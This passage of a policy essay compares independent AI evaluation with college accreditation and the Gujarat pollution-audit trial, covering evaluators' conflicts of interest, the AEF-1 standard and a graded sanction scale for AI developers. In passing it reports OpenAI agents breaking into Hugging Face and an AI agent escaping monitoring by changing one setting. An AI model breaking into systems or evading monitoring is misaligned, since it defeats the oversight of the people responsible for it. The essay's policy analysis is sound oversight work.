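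Accreditors must have rules on conflicts of interest too. Commissioners typically leave the room when the board discusses their own college, and reviewers don't visit a college that has recently employed them. Such rules work if a few people have a conflict, but much less well if many have the same one. This happened at ACICS, an accreditor of mainly for-profit colleges, when executives of for-profit colleges under investigation sat on its board.

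### Favours, shared assumptions and direct conflicts

Peer reviewers might go easy on colleges that may later review them. In a large accreditor, an exchange of favours between two particular colleges is unlikely. Suppose an accreditor with 750 member colleges sends every campus eight reviewers, picked at random from different colleges. A dean who has just reviewed College A then has only about a 1% chance of seeing someone from College A on the next team to visit the dean's own college. Leniency would have to be a general habit, with reviewers treating every college as they hope their own will be treated. This is plausible but hard to prove, because few severe sanctions could also mean that most colleges are adequate.

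There are too few AI developers to prevent reviewers from soon being reviewed by the labs they assessed. Curi reports that in September 2026 Elon Musk suggested American and Chinese labs could review each other's models. With perhaps half a dozen labs taking part, each would soon be judged by one it had judged. They might trade favours or, because they compete fiercely, be unfairly harsh.

People who have spent their careers in one field also tend to agree about what is normal. Administrators reviewing a college may accept that it loses half its students because their own colleges lose nearly as many, even if they have no conflict of interest and aren't trying to do the college a favour. AI evaluators and developers' safety staff often read the same research and worry about the same catastrophes. This could make evaluators too tolerant of a company whose safety team they respect. It could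 also hurt the developer by leading evaluators to overstate dangers that other people consider remote. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, starts from the opposite outlook and calls the idea that AI is poised to destroy humanity a crank claim.

A direct conflict is a tie between one reviewer and one organisation, such as shares, a job offer or a spouse on the board. It is the easiest problem to fix, because a colleague can replace the reviewer. If the whole field shares an assumption, it makes more sense to add people from outside the field. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks developers to host several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.

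The number of organisations can overstate how separate they are, though. OpenAI is hosting both METR and Transluce, and Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser to Transluce. They are still two organisations, but this tie makes them less independent of each other.

### Jobs, marriages and money

Bak-Coleman has mapped dozens of links between AI companies, charities and evaluators. He made the map with extensive help from AI and invites corrections, so the individual cases deserve more weight than the map as a whole.

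Several of these ties involve people who worked for or advised a developer before helping to review its models. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR in 2025, and METR credits him in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which covered OpenAI. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people and contributed to the system card for its model GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on how models, including GPT-4o, behave in conversations about mental health. Neither man hid his connection to OpenAI. Bak-Coleman found both connections on the men's own websites, and nothing suggests that either changed a finding.

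A past job can also leave someone hostile to a former employer. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, and Bak-Coleman presents his career as an example of the revolving door. But Hedley also helped organise a 2025 campaign against OpenAI's plan to become a more conventional for-profit company, so OpenAI might reasonably object that such an assessor is biased against it.

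The most awkward case is METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. One of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time. METR reported this in the disclosure section of its assessment, which is Bak-Coleman's source. The disclosure follows METR's policy, which it summarises as reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest.

It's unclear which finding Anthropic would have preferred. A report that AI had doubled the company's pace was unwelcome under its safety policy but could appeal to investors, and Bak-Coleman says the assessment preceded a stock-market listing. Readers can't correct for a bias without knowing its direction, so disclosing the job talks was useful but not enough. The evaluator should have stepped aside when the talks began.

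The best-known family tie concerns the investigation into the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that he joined after the investigation had ended. That is a good answer if he and OpenAI also began discussing the seat after the investigation, but Curi doesn't report the spokesperson saying when those talks began. Because the foundation controls OpenAI, the investigator now has a direct conflict of interest in any future METR assessment of the company.

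Curi also mentions an Anthropic employee who had recently moved to METR. That matters mostly if METR assigns the newcomer to Anthropic.

Ties through donors are harder to assess. Gyges traces a chain from METR to Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation METR split off from, and later a programme at the research institute RAND that gave METR $10 million. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the RAND money to reach METR, but concedes that this is unproven. METR is more directly linked to Anthropic through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which METR lists as a supporter. The fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led an early investment in Anthropic. METR's ban on donations from frontier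 developers' employees doesn't mention the developers' investors.

Bak-Coleman expects people to reply that some of these investors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. He argues that the public will still distrust the structure, and he compares it with health research funded by tobacco companies. The comparison goes too far because Philip Morris itself paid for the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, whereas METR takes no money from Anthropic, and nobody has shown that a donor tried to influence its work. An investor's gift gives outsiders some reason for doubt, but much less than a job offer to the person writing the report.

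### What AEF-1 asks

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations, published the AEF-1 standard in December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. METR staff contributed to the standard, according to METR's *november 2025 progress report* (2025). Evaluators therefore helped write the standard used to assess their own independence, much as colleges help write accreditors' standards.

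AEF-1 first requires that the developer has not exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". This rules out a subsidiary presented as an independent evaluator. But a client that supplied a third of an evaluator's income could have great influence over it without controlling it in the ordinary sense. FAR.AI's 10% limit on income from developers is easier to check.

The Forum's letter of September 2026 gives the clearest rule on payment. Embedded evaluators should accept no payment or other reward that depends on their findings, and developers should not own or govern them. Evaluators may charge ordinary fees but should have no other significant business with the developer. Accenture's wider business with Anthropic would probably break this rule, as would large sales of Apollo's monitoring software to a company it was assessing.

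AEF-1 calls for disclosure of equity, including any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator and any shares held directly by an evaluator's spouse, equivalent partner or dependant. Bak-Coleman points out that no specific question would catch an evaluator who had given his shares to his sister. The federal definition of a public member on an accreditor's board does cover siblings.

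AEF-1 asks whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. METR answered no for the evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic. That answer was correct, but the question is too narrow because it leaves out talks about future jobs.

AEF-1 also has a general requirement that evaluators disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. This weakens Bak-Coleman's criticism somewhat, since a conscientious evaluator would report a job offer without being asked specifically. He claims only that the checklist has no prompt for such cases. Prompts still matter, because an evaluator who believes an old consulting job is irrelevant won't mention it unless asked.

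### Which of the objections hold up

The objection about recent employment is right, and the Forum could fix the problem by adding one question. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months, and the standard disclosure form for medical journals covers the previous 36. Either period would have covered Cunningham's move and probably Hewitt's consulting. These journals mostly ask only for disclosure, though, so an author with a declared interest can still publish.

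Pending job offers need more than disclosure, because the evaluator may soon gain or lose personally from the report's findings. Recusal can weaken a small team. Losing one full-time person would have cut METR's two-and-a-half-person team at Anthropic by 40%. A developer could also use a recusal rule to remove the evaluator asking the hardest questions, by offering that person a job. The terms of an assessment should therefore forbid the developer to recruit team members until they have published their report.

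Bak-Coleman's example of a competitor's stake is Anthropic's April 2025 investment in Goodfire, which is assessing models at OpenAI. He acknowledges that nothing public shows Anthropic controlling Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not bar the assessment. A competitor's stake would give an assessor a reason to be too harsh, or to let valuable information reach the competitor, rather than to be lenient. OpenAI can protect itself against both, and presumably knew about the investment. The public has more reason to worry about OpenAI's own reported interest in buying Goodfire.

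When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write medical guidelines, they count it as a conflict of interest if a panel member has ties to a company whose drug or device competes with one under discussion. The member may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. An AI evaluator could similarly let a specialist with a conflict explain how a system works while someone else decides what to conclude.

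The objection about donors is fair in principle but hard to turn into a rule. Google, Meta and Microsoft are in most index funds, so almost anyone with a pension owns a small stake in a developer. A workable rule would cover only donors who supply a substantial part of an evaluator's budget, say 5%, and who have large direct holdings in a developer. METR already names many of its donors. If it also disclosed the size of the largest gifts and whether those donors have invested in a company it assesses, it would answer most of the criticism without turning away the money.

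| Case | AEF-1's specific questions | A stricter rule that would apply |
|---|---|---|
| METR evaluator discussing a job with Anthropic | Not caught | Recusal from the start of talks |
| Cunningham's earlier job at OpenAI | Not caught | Disclosure for 36 or 48 months |
| Hewitt's earlier consulting for OpenAI | Not caught | Disclosure for 36 or 48 months |
| Anthropic's investment in Goodfire | Disclosure, if Anthropic still holds the shares | No vote on conclusions about a competitor |
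| Evaluators' donors who have invested in developers | Not caught | Disclosure of large gifts and holdings |

### Is the pool of experts too small for strict rules?

AI companies and safety officials told Curi that their research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading labs are well suited to evaluating models. This is partly true. Gyges reports that METR has about 35 employees. A lifelong ban on former insiders would also make evaluators easier to mislead.

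The argument is much weaker against narrower rules. Suppose six of an evaluator's 35 employees had left OpenAI within the past two years. If the evaluator barred those six from assessing OpenAI, it would still have 29 people for the work, and the six could assess Google. Their absence would matter most if only they understood a particular system, but they could then brief their colleagues without writing the conclusions.

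Much of an audit also doesn't require experience training models. An accountant can trace a sample of alerts through a company's records, and a security specialist from another industry can check who has access to a model's files. Curi notes that Booz Allen, a large defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients. Large contractors may have commercial conflicts too, but hiring a few people from outside AI would make a team less dependent on one social circle. The small pool is a good reason to let former insiders take part, but it doesn't justify having one lead the audit of a company that employed them last year.

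### Disclosure, recusal, divestment and cooling-off

Disclosure takes little effort and excludes no reviewers, so it suits weak or old ties, but it can backfire. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore published an experiment in 2005 in which advisers helped other people estimate the value of coins in a jar. The advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. Those who had to disclose this gave even more inflated advice, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning, and the people they advised did not discount it enough. A disclosure paragraph at the end of an AI evaluation could have a similar effect. It leaves readers to judge how much a conflict matters without access to the evidence.

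Recusal removes the reviewer from the decision, so it is the better remedy when a reviewer is discussing a job with the organisation under review, has a close relative there or owns a substantial shareholding in it. It works only if the reviewer also stays out of informal discussions, which is hard in an office of 35 people. If the auditor's chief executive or a major funder has the conflict, the whole auditing organisation may need to withdraw, or at least ask another evaluator to check its conclusions.

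Divestment is the simpler remedy when the conflict comes from owning shares. A reviewer with shares in Google can sell them in minutes and so meet a no-equity rule like Anthropic's. A former employee of a private developer may have to wait until the company arranges a sale. Until then, recusal, which Apollo Research already requires, is the only reliable option. Selling shares also doesn't remove conflicts that come from friendships or the hope of returning to an old employer.

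A cooling-off period covers the jobs a reviewer holds before and after an assessment. The main danger with reviewers who come from a developer is that they will judge their own work or a recent manager's. Developers replace their models so quickly that a two-year wait would usually be enough to stop reviewers from judging their own work, though friendships can last longer. A two-year ban on assessing a former employer, with disclosure required for four years, would have barred Cunningham from METR's work on OpenAI but not from its work on the other three companies in the Frontier Risk Report.

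Stopping evaluators from leaving for a developer is more difficult. Dario Amodei has cited bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators, and US law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before they work for a bank they oversaw. METR couldn't easily impose the same rule by contract, because California voids most agreements that stop people from taking a job elsewhere. Legislators could require the wait by law. But a waiting period would make evaluators' jobs less attractive, and developers already pay far more, so a fair law would pay people during the year they wait.

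US accounting law puts the restriction on the audit firm instead. A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm within the past year. A similar rule for AI would leave employees free to move, but a developer could remove an unwelcome evaluator by hiring one of its leaders. A developer that hired someone senior from its evaluator should therefore have to pay for a second organisation to review that evaluator's recent findings.

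## Sanctions, and why accreditors seldom use the severe ones

A reviewer with good evidence against a college and no ties to it may still be reluctant to punish it. In June 2011, Infotech Career College in California and Mountain State University in West Virginia both received serious sanctions from their accreditors. Infotech's accreditor lifted its sanction three months later. Mountain State lost access to federal aid after a year and closed soon afterwards. In *Watching the Watchdogs*, Flores (2016) accepts that the two colleges may have had different problems, but argues that a college's fate also depends on which accreditor it has.

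### From a warning to withdrawal

In 2014 the regional accreditors, which oversee most public and nonprofit colleges, agreed on common names for their sanctions. A warning means a college fails at least one standard, and probation means the failure is serious. An order to "show cause" requires the college to explain why it should keep its accreditation. Withdrawal ends the college's accreditation and its access to federal aid.

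National accreditors, which mostly oversee for-profit career colleges, had no agreed definitions of their own. Flores found that one gave colleges 30 days to answer a show-cause order, while the Higher Learning Commission, a regional accreditor, allowed up to a year. Accreditors also have milder options, such as asking for extra reports or renewing accreditation for a shorter period.

### How often accreditors punish colleges

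In *Education Should Strengthen Oversight of Schools and Accreditors* (2014), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, analysed sanctions in the Department of Education's accreditation database from October 2009 to March 2014. Accreditors had imposed at least 984 sanctions on 621 colleges, about 8% of those they oversaw. They put 328 colleges on probation and withdrew accreditation from 66, or about 1%. The number of milder sanctions may be higher, because accreditors did not have to report warnings or show-cause orders.

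The GAO then tested whether accreditors acted against the colleges with the worst results. It combined graduation rates, loan defaults and other student outcomes into one score, and compared the bottom quarter of colleges with the top quarter. On average, accreditors were no more likely to put colleges in the bottom quarter on probation or withdraw their accreditation. Adjusting for students' income, race, age and part-time study did not change this result. But accreditors were more likely to act against colleges with weak finances.

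This average combines regional accreditors, which acted more often against colleges with weaker outcomes, and national accreditors, which did not. Accreditors cited finances in 75 of the 127 probations and withdrawals from the 2012 financial year, but they also cited academic quality in 61.

Sanctioned colleges have also had worse graduation and loan default rates on average. But if the government made their average the minimum, a substantial part of American higher education would fail to meet it. Some colleges that kept their accreditation did worse on both measures than any college that lost it. Accreditors may have overlooked many bad colleges, or these figures may be too crude to distinguish a bad college from one whose students face unusual difficulties.

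More recent data suggest that accreditors seldom discipline a college specifically for its results. Cooper's *Accreditors rarely enforce student outcomes standards at colleges* describes a study by College101, a research group for which he once consulted. Of the nearly 32,000 accreditor actions the study covered from 2012 to 2021, fewer than 3% concerned poor student outcomes or low-quality programmes. Most accreditor actions are routine, such as renewing accreditation, so a low percentage is partly to be expected. The stronger evidence is that only 83 of the 1,146 colleges with graduation rates below 40% faced discipline over quality in those ten years.

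College 101's own summary, *Report on Oversight of College Academic Quality by Higher Education Accreditors*, puts the share for regional accreditors at 1%. This can be consistent with the GAO's finding that regional accreditors focused on weaker colleges, because the GAO counted every probation and withdrawal, whatever the reason. If an accreditor punished a college for its budget deficit, and the college also had a low graduation rate, the case would count in the GAO's analysis but not in College 101's.

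CHEA's latest *Almanac Quarterly Updates* list 76 withdrawals among 1,234 actions from October to December 2025. Accreditors of individual programmes, such as nursing degrees, accounted for 62 of the withdrawals, so at most 14 involved whole colleges. CHEA does not say how many of the 76 were voluntary, which makes it hard to tell how often the accreditor ended the relationship.

Some colleges leave their accreditor by choice. ACCSC, which accredits career colleges, lists a Massachusetts massage school that left voluntarily in October 2025 while fully accredited. The University of the People, an online university, left DEAC, which accredits distance education, on 31 December. An accreditor can also withdraw accreditation after a college has closed. ACCSC (2026) announced in February that it was withdrawing accreditation from the Healing Arts Center in Missouri because the school had shut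 abruptly five months earlier. CHEA's total of 76 withdrawals may include cases like these, so it would be a mistake to assume that all of them were punishments.

### Quiet correction or leniency

Accreditors reasonably reply that they fix problems before a severe sanction becomes necessary. An official from an association of accreditors told the GAO that some accreditors would work with a college on its programmes instead of punishing it. Several accreditors also said they enforce standards by turning away weak applicants, which these counts leave out.

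Some evidence supports them. Flores found that 92% of colleges under serious sanction from a regional accreditor were still under sanction or had lost accreditation a year later. This suggests that accreditors supervise such colleges for a long time, though it could also mean that they put off a decision. A college under pressure may also close before its accreditor acts, as the College of Chicago did in June 2026 while under a show-cause order from ACCET, another career-college accreditor. That closure would not count as a withdrawal of accreditation, even if the order hastened it.

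The regional accreditors did their own review of colleges with low graduation rates. C-RAC (2018), their joint council, reported that these colleges were improving advising and student support, but that colleges with much higher graduation rates were also making significant changes. This isn't evidence that the accreditors' attention caused the changes or that the changes worked.

To tell whether an accreditor seldom imposes severe sanctions because colleges fix their problems or because it is lenient, researchers would need a record of every serious problem it found, including those it raised privately. The record would give the date, what the accreditor demanded, and what evidence persuaded it that the college had complied. Someone independent could check a random sample two years later to see whether the problems had been fixed. For an accreditor that had raised 100 problems without expelling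 anyone, a low sanction rate would be a sign of success if colleges had fixed 90 of them, but would look like leniency if 60 remained. Some colleges recover from a bad year without help, so researchers should also compare colleges whose accreditors intervened with similar colleges whose accreditors did not.

Another test is whether the accreditor already knew about a fault at a college, and was pressing for a correction, when prosecutors or journalists exposed it. The accreditor's files should show this. If they contain no record of it, quiet correction can't be the explanation.

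Little of this information is public. In 2016, federal rules required accreditors to tell the government when they imposed probation, but not to explain why they lifted it. Ithaka S+R's *What Commission Action Letters Reveal* analyses the letters that one western accreditor sent to colleges from 2012 to 2024. Those letters would be a good place to start.

### Why accreditors hesitate

Withdrawing accreditation can close a college, and an accreditor that acts too early may destroy one that could have recovered. Some of the 18 experts the GAO brought together for *Expert Views of U.S. Accreditation* (2017) said that this prospect makes accreditors hesitate. Delay also harms people who will enrol next year, but this harm is harder to see because they don't yet know that they have anything to lose, while current students and staff can protest against a closure.

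Politicians may take the college's side. The accreditor of California's community colleges had a serious-sanction rate of 18% in Flores's study, the highest of any regional accreditor. By 2014 members of Congress were demanding more oversight of the accreditor. Its president replied, in the Los Angeles Times' *Critics call for more oversight of California accreditation panel* (2014), that federal officials were urging it to make colleges resolve problems quickly, and that Congress gave colleges only two years to do so. A representative of one accreditor told the GAO that policymakers generally think accreditors withdraw accreditation too rarely, but that when one does, the public in the affected region may call it too punitive.

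Colleges also sue their accreditors. When ACICS, the accreditor of mainly for-profit colleges, tried to revoke Bristol University's accreditation, a federal judge stopped it. According to Inside Higher Ed, the judge reasoned that without accreditation the university would "cease operations" and its students could no longer attend classes. The court thus blocked the sanction partly because it was so severe. Some of the GAO's experts wanted to protect accreditors from such lawsuits. That protection would make accreditors bolder but leave colleges with less recourse against bad decisions.

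Vague standards make these cases harder to win. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, found that no regional accreditor clearly defined poor performance or explained how a college's results would lead to action against it. Finances are easier to judge. Accreditors told the GAO that they review audited financial statements every year, and one employed a full-time financial analyst. This is probably a large part of why they prefer financial grounds, since a finding about cash flow is easier to defend than one about whether students learned enough.

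Accreditors can also follow procedure instead of making a decision. *How a College Accrediting Agency Failed To Protect Students From a Decade of Fraud* (Center for American Progress, 2021) describes an accreditor that could apparently follow all its rules for overseeing a troubled chain of colleges and still not stop the abuse until far too late. If each warning starts a new period for improvement, an accreditor can put off a decision for years.

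An accreditor that expels a college loses that college's dues, which may matter more when a few large companies own many of the campuses. Miller (2016), in *ACICS Must Go*, calculated that 17 colleges and companies under investigation had received 52% of the federal aid that went to ACICS-approved colleges over three years. Expelling them all would have removed much of ACICS's reason to exist.

### ACICS, Corinthian and ITT

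The best-known failure of American accreditation involved Corinthian Colleges, a for-profit chain that enrolled more than 110,000 students at its peak in 2010. ACICS accredited Corinthian's Everest campuses, and Miller describes what ACICS did as the evidence against the chain grew.

In 2013 ACICS renewed the accreditation of several Corinthian campuses. Within months, the Department of Education demanded documents to support the job-placement rates that Corinthian advertised. The next year the Department delayed the company's federal money, which forced it to start winding down. In November 2014, five months into the wind-down, ACICS named two Corinthian campuses to its "honor roll" of colleges with an excellent understanding of accreditation. Corinthian closed its last campuses in April 2015. ACICS did not issue a show-cause order to an Everest campus until late that year, after the company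 had gone bankrupt and sold most of its campuses.

Miller was campaigning to end ACICS's recognition, and most of the colleges and companies he lists as under investigation had not admitted fault. The timing is still hard to excuse, because ACICS could have withheld an award without deciding whether the allegations were true. Its former director told senators that ACICS had found no evidence that Corinthian lied to students, but the Department and California's attorney general both found that the company had misrepresented its placement rates. The government eventually cancelled $5.8 billion in loans for 560,000 borrowers, according to the Department's *Education Department Approves $5.8 Billion Group Discharge*.

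ACICS was tougher on ITT Technical Institute, another large for-profit chain, though by then ACICS's own recognition was up for review. In April 2016 it said ITT had not shown that it met certain standards, as Fortune (2016) reported. By August it had found ITT "unlikely to become" compliant.

The Department had more options than an accreditor, and it used them in steps. In 2014 it required ITT to post a financial guarantee worth 10% of its yearly federal aid, to cover refunds and cancelled loans if campuses closed. It raised that to 20% in June 2016. In August, according to Yuma News Now's *Department of Education bans ITT from enrolling new Title IV students*, it raised the guarantee to 40%, or about $247 million, barred ITT from enrolling new students who relied on federal aid, and barred its executives from receiving bonuses.

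ITT closed in September, stranding about 35,000 students. The government later cancelled another $3.9 billion in loans, according to the White House's *Education Department Approves $3.9 Billion Group Discharge for 208,000 Borrowers*. The Department's steps were nominally gradual, but a company that got about two-thirds of its revenue from federal aid could not survive the last one. Smaller restrictions several years earlier would have given ITT more chance to reform, and fewer students would have enrolled in the meantime.

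The government then found it just as hard to punish ACICS. Before the Department ruled, Miller told Fortune that the fear of ACICS "being too big to fail" was the only thing saving it (*This watchdog of for-profit colleges is in danger of getting shut down*, 2016). The Department still withdrew recognition in December 2016, which gave ACICS's colleges 18 months to find another accreditor.

ACICS sued, and in March 2018 a federal judge ruled that the Department had wrongly failed to consider more than 36,000 pages of relevant material, according to the law firm Cooley's *ACICS Recognition Reinstated* (2018). Betsy DeVos, President Trump's education secretary, restored recognition the next month while she reconsidered the case. PBS's *Trump administration makes another move to revive the for-profit college industry* reports that her department then found that ACICS met 19 of 21 relevant criteria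 and gave it a year to meet the other two.

In 2020 *USA Today* found that ACICS had approved a South Dakota college with no evidence of students or faculty, according to iNFOnews' *Accreditor of for-profit colleges loses federal recognition*. The U.S. Department of Education ended ACICS's recognition again in August 2022, after the department's staff, its advisory committee and a senior official recommended or approved doing so. ACICS decided not to appeal and announced that it would shut down.

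ACICS accredited 237 colleges when it first lost recognition and 27 when it lost it for good nearly six years later, according to India Education Diary's *U.S. Department of Education Terminates Federal Recognition of ACICS*. The 2016 decision therefore had a large effect even though a court undid it. It might have survived in court if the Department had read what ACICS sent.

### What follows an adverse AI audit

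A bad finding about an AI developer may lead to publication, a review by the company's board, a fine or nothing. Publication is the most likely outcome if the contract allows it. METR, for example, published its view that Anthropic's models of mid-July 2026 had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, but it had no power to make Anthropic act. Any consequence depended on Anthropic's safety policy, which Anthropic applies to itself.

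A board can do more, such as delay a release or dismiss a chief executive. OpenAI's pilot lets Transluce take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the foundation that controls the company. But the committee doesn't have to accept an assessor's conclusion. A board that stops a profitable product also faces some of the same pressures as an accreditor that closes a college.

Regulators can fine a company only for breaking a law or an order, and a critical audit report is at most evidence that it did. Facebook, for example, agreed to its $5 billion settlement after regulators charged it with violating an order, not after a bad report from its assessor. Penalties under the Illinois law will give auditors' findings more weight, but the law doesn't require audits until 2028. Until then, a developer that dislikes a finding can usually ignore it and choose a different evaluator next time.

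### A graded scale for AI developers

AI auditing needs sanctions that are mild enough to use often and a severe one that someone is willing to use. The accreditors' record suggests that the auditor should not be the one to impose the severe sanction. An auditor that could stop a model from operating would risk losing a client, being sued, and drawing complaints from users if it did so, and it could avoid these risks by calling a serious fault minor. It will find it easier to report what it sees if someone else decides on the sanction.

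| Step | When to use it | What happens | Who holds the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated correction plan | A fault that poses no immediate danger | The developer fixes it by a set date and the auditor retests | Auditor |
| Public notice | The developer misses the date or fails the retest | The auditor announces the failure without details that would help attackers | Auditor, with no veto for the developer |
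| Limits on deployment | A serious fault, or one that remains after public notice | The developer stops the affected use, adds no customers or delays a more capable model | Regulator; the developer's board can act sooner |
| Suspension | Immediate danger, or a breach of the limits | The developer takes the model out of service or pauses its training | Regulator, with a court hearing within days |

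Suppose an auditor finds, as METR did at Anthropic, that an AI agent can escape the company's monitoring by changing one setting. The developer gets 14 days to close the gap. On the fifteenth day the auditor retries the change, and if it still works, the auditor announces that the developer has missed a deadline on monitoring. The regulator then has a week to bar agents from the affected systems or publish its reasons for not doing so. If the developer keeps running agents there despite a ban, the regulator suspends the model. If agents were already using the gap to do damage, the regulator could impose limits on the first day.

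The deadlines must be short, because the two years that Congress allowed colleges would cover several generations of AI models. A missed deadline should also lead automatically to the next step unless someone gives written reasons for an extension. Otherwise a developer could get one correction plan after another, as troubled colleges get repeated periods for improvement.

The third step fills the gap that makes accreditors reluctant to use severe sanctions. A few of the GAO's experts proposed a similar status for colleges, which would let a weak college keep part of its federal aid while it improved. Limits on deployment can be narrower still. A regulator could stop a model from operating unsupervised inside the developer's own network without restricting the public chatbot. Restricting only the use where the fault was found is also safer than demanding a large deposit. A deposit could bankrupt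 a small developer, as ITT's guarantee may have helped to close ITT, but would have little effect on Google.

Even suspension need not put an AI company out of business, because a developer can often move its customers back to an earlier model. A college that loses its accreditation has nothing comparable to offer its students. The regulator should still require a plan for customers in advance, much as the Department told ITT to arrange for other colleges to take its students. A hospital that relies on a model needs to know what will replace it, and a regulator will be more willing to suspend the model if the developer has already planned a replacement.

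Only a government can safely hold the last two powers, because a developer can walk away from a private contract. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and fine it for refusing. An American regulator would need a legislature to grant it similar authority, and it would need enough technical staff to understand an auditor's report. It would also need to keep a careful record of the developer's side, since the Department of Education lost to ACICS over evidence it had not considered.

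A regulator can be timid too, especially if millions of people use the model or the developer has friends in government. If the regulator had to respond publicly to each serious finding, people could at least see when it failed to act. Suspension also works only while the developer controls the model. Once people have downloaded a model's files, neither the developer nor the regulator can recall every copy, so any limit on such a model has to come before its release.

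## Funding auditors without letting developers hire them

A regulator with all the powers it needs can still fail if auditors tell it that nothing is wrong. This happened in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court in 1996 ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to hire outside auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. By 2009 the regulator, the factories and the auditors all agreed that the reports were unreliable. The regulator was willing to punish polluters, and in a single year it cut off the utilities of about one in ten of the factories that researchers later studied. But it reviewed the audits largely as a formality.

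### The Gujarat trial

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a market in which each factory chose and paid its auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently never took all the readings.

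The trial covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant (about $900). Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

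Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but backchecks found that 41% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they were least likely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Under the new system, they made about 80% fewer such false reports.

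About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories with assigned auditors than at the other plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network behind the trial, puts the reduction at 28%. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers cap the highest readings.

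Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely imposed severe penalties for smaller violations, so honest audits gave those factories little reason to pollute less. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10%.

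### What the trial shows about payment

The researchers tested their changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The trial therefore strongly supports the package as a whole, but it is only weak evidence for central payment alone. The pool also held money raised for the study, so the trial did not test how plants behave when they must pay for an auditor they did not choose.

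Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the share of readings they reported as within the limit was 18 percentage points lower at the plants where researchers had assigned them. Better auditors or richer audit firms can't explain that difference. Reported pollution also jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy bonuses began, though the researchers had no randomised comparison for the bonuses.

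Changing who pays the auditor may achieve little on its own, as the earlier worked example suggests. In that example, an audit firm could expect to lose $1 million by hiding a fault and $3 million by reporting it, because reporting made the developer 30 percentage points more likely to take away business worth $10 million. If the fee passed through a central pool but the developer still chose its auditor, these amounts would stay the same and the firm would still hide the fault.

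A higher fee would give the firm more to lose if a regulator barred it, but even if the possible loss rose from $20 million to $30 million, the expected cost of hiding the fault would be only $1.5 million. Backchecks could make reporting the fault the better choice by making detection more likely, and assignment could do so by preventing the developer from dismissing the auditor. Duflo and colleagues similarly doubt that higher pay alone would have changed much in Gujarat. They also expected backchecks to be a weak incentive while factories could still look for lenient auditors.

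A blogger writing as gulzar05 (2015) objects that the trial compared a sensible system with a very bad one, and that nobody needed an expensive experiment to learn which was better. On this view, the trial mainly gave reformers inside the regulator some momentum. The blogger is right about the old system, and this matters for AI because auditors in Gujarat sold reports for less than the measurements cost, while nothing suggests that AI evaluators do anything similar. Assigning AI auditors may still be worthwhile, but there is less false reporting to remove, so another 80% reduction is unlikely.

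Assigning auditors also did not make every factory submit to an audit. Each year, about three in ten factories with assigned auditors filed no report, roughly the same share as under the old system. Some had closed, some disputed that the rule applied to them, and others risked a penalty.

### What Gujarat kept

The regulator's leaders approved the reforms in 2012 but needed the court's permission, which came only in 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors at random, so neither officials nor auditors can choose who inspects a particular factory. Factories pay a fixed price.

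J-PAL's 2015 announcement, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, also promised checks on the auditors' accuracy, but these had not begun four years later. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), published by 3ie, which helped to fund the trial, found that officials were still reading the reports themselves and that nobody was repeating measurements on site. 3ie suggests that the regulator may have lacked staff or money, or that existing auditors may have resisted. Without these checks, an auditor can accept a bribe or skip the measurements with little risk of being caught. Nobody appears to have tested whether the permanent scheme works as well as the trial did.

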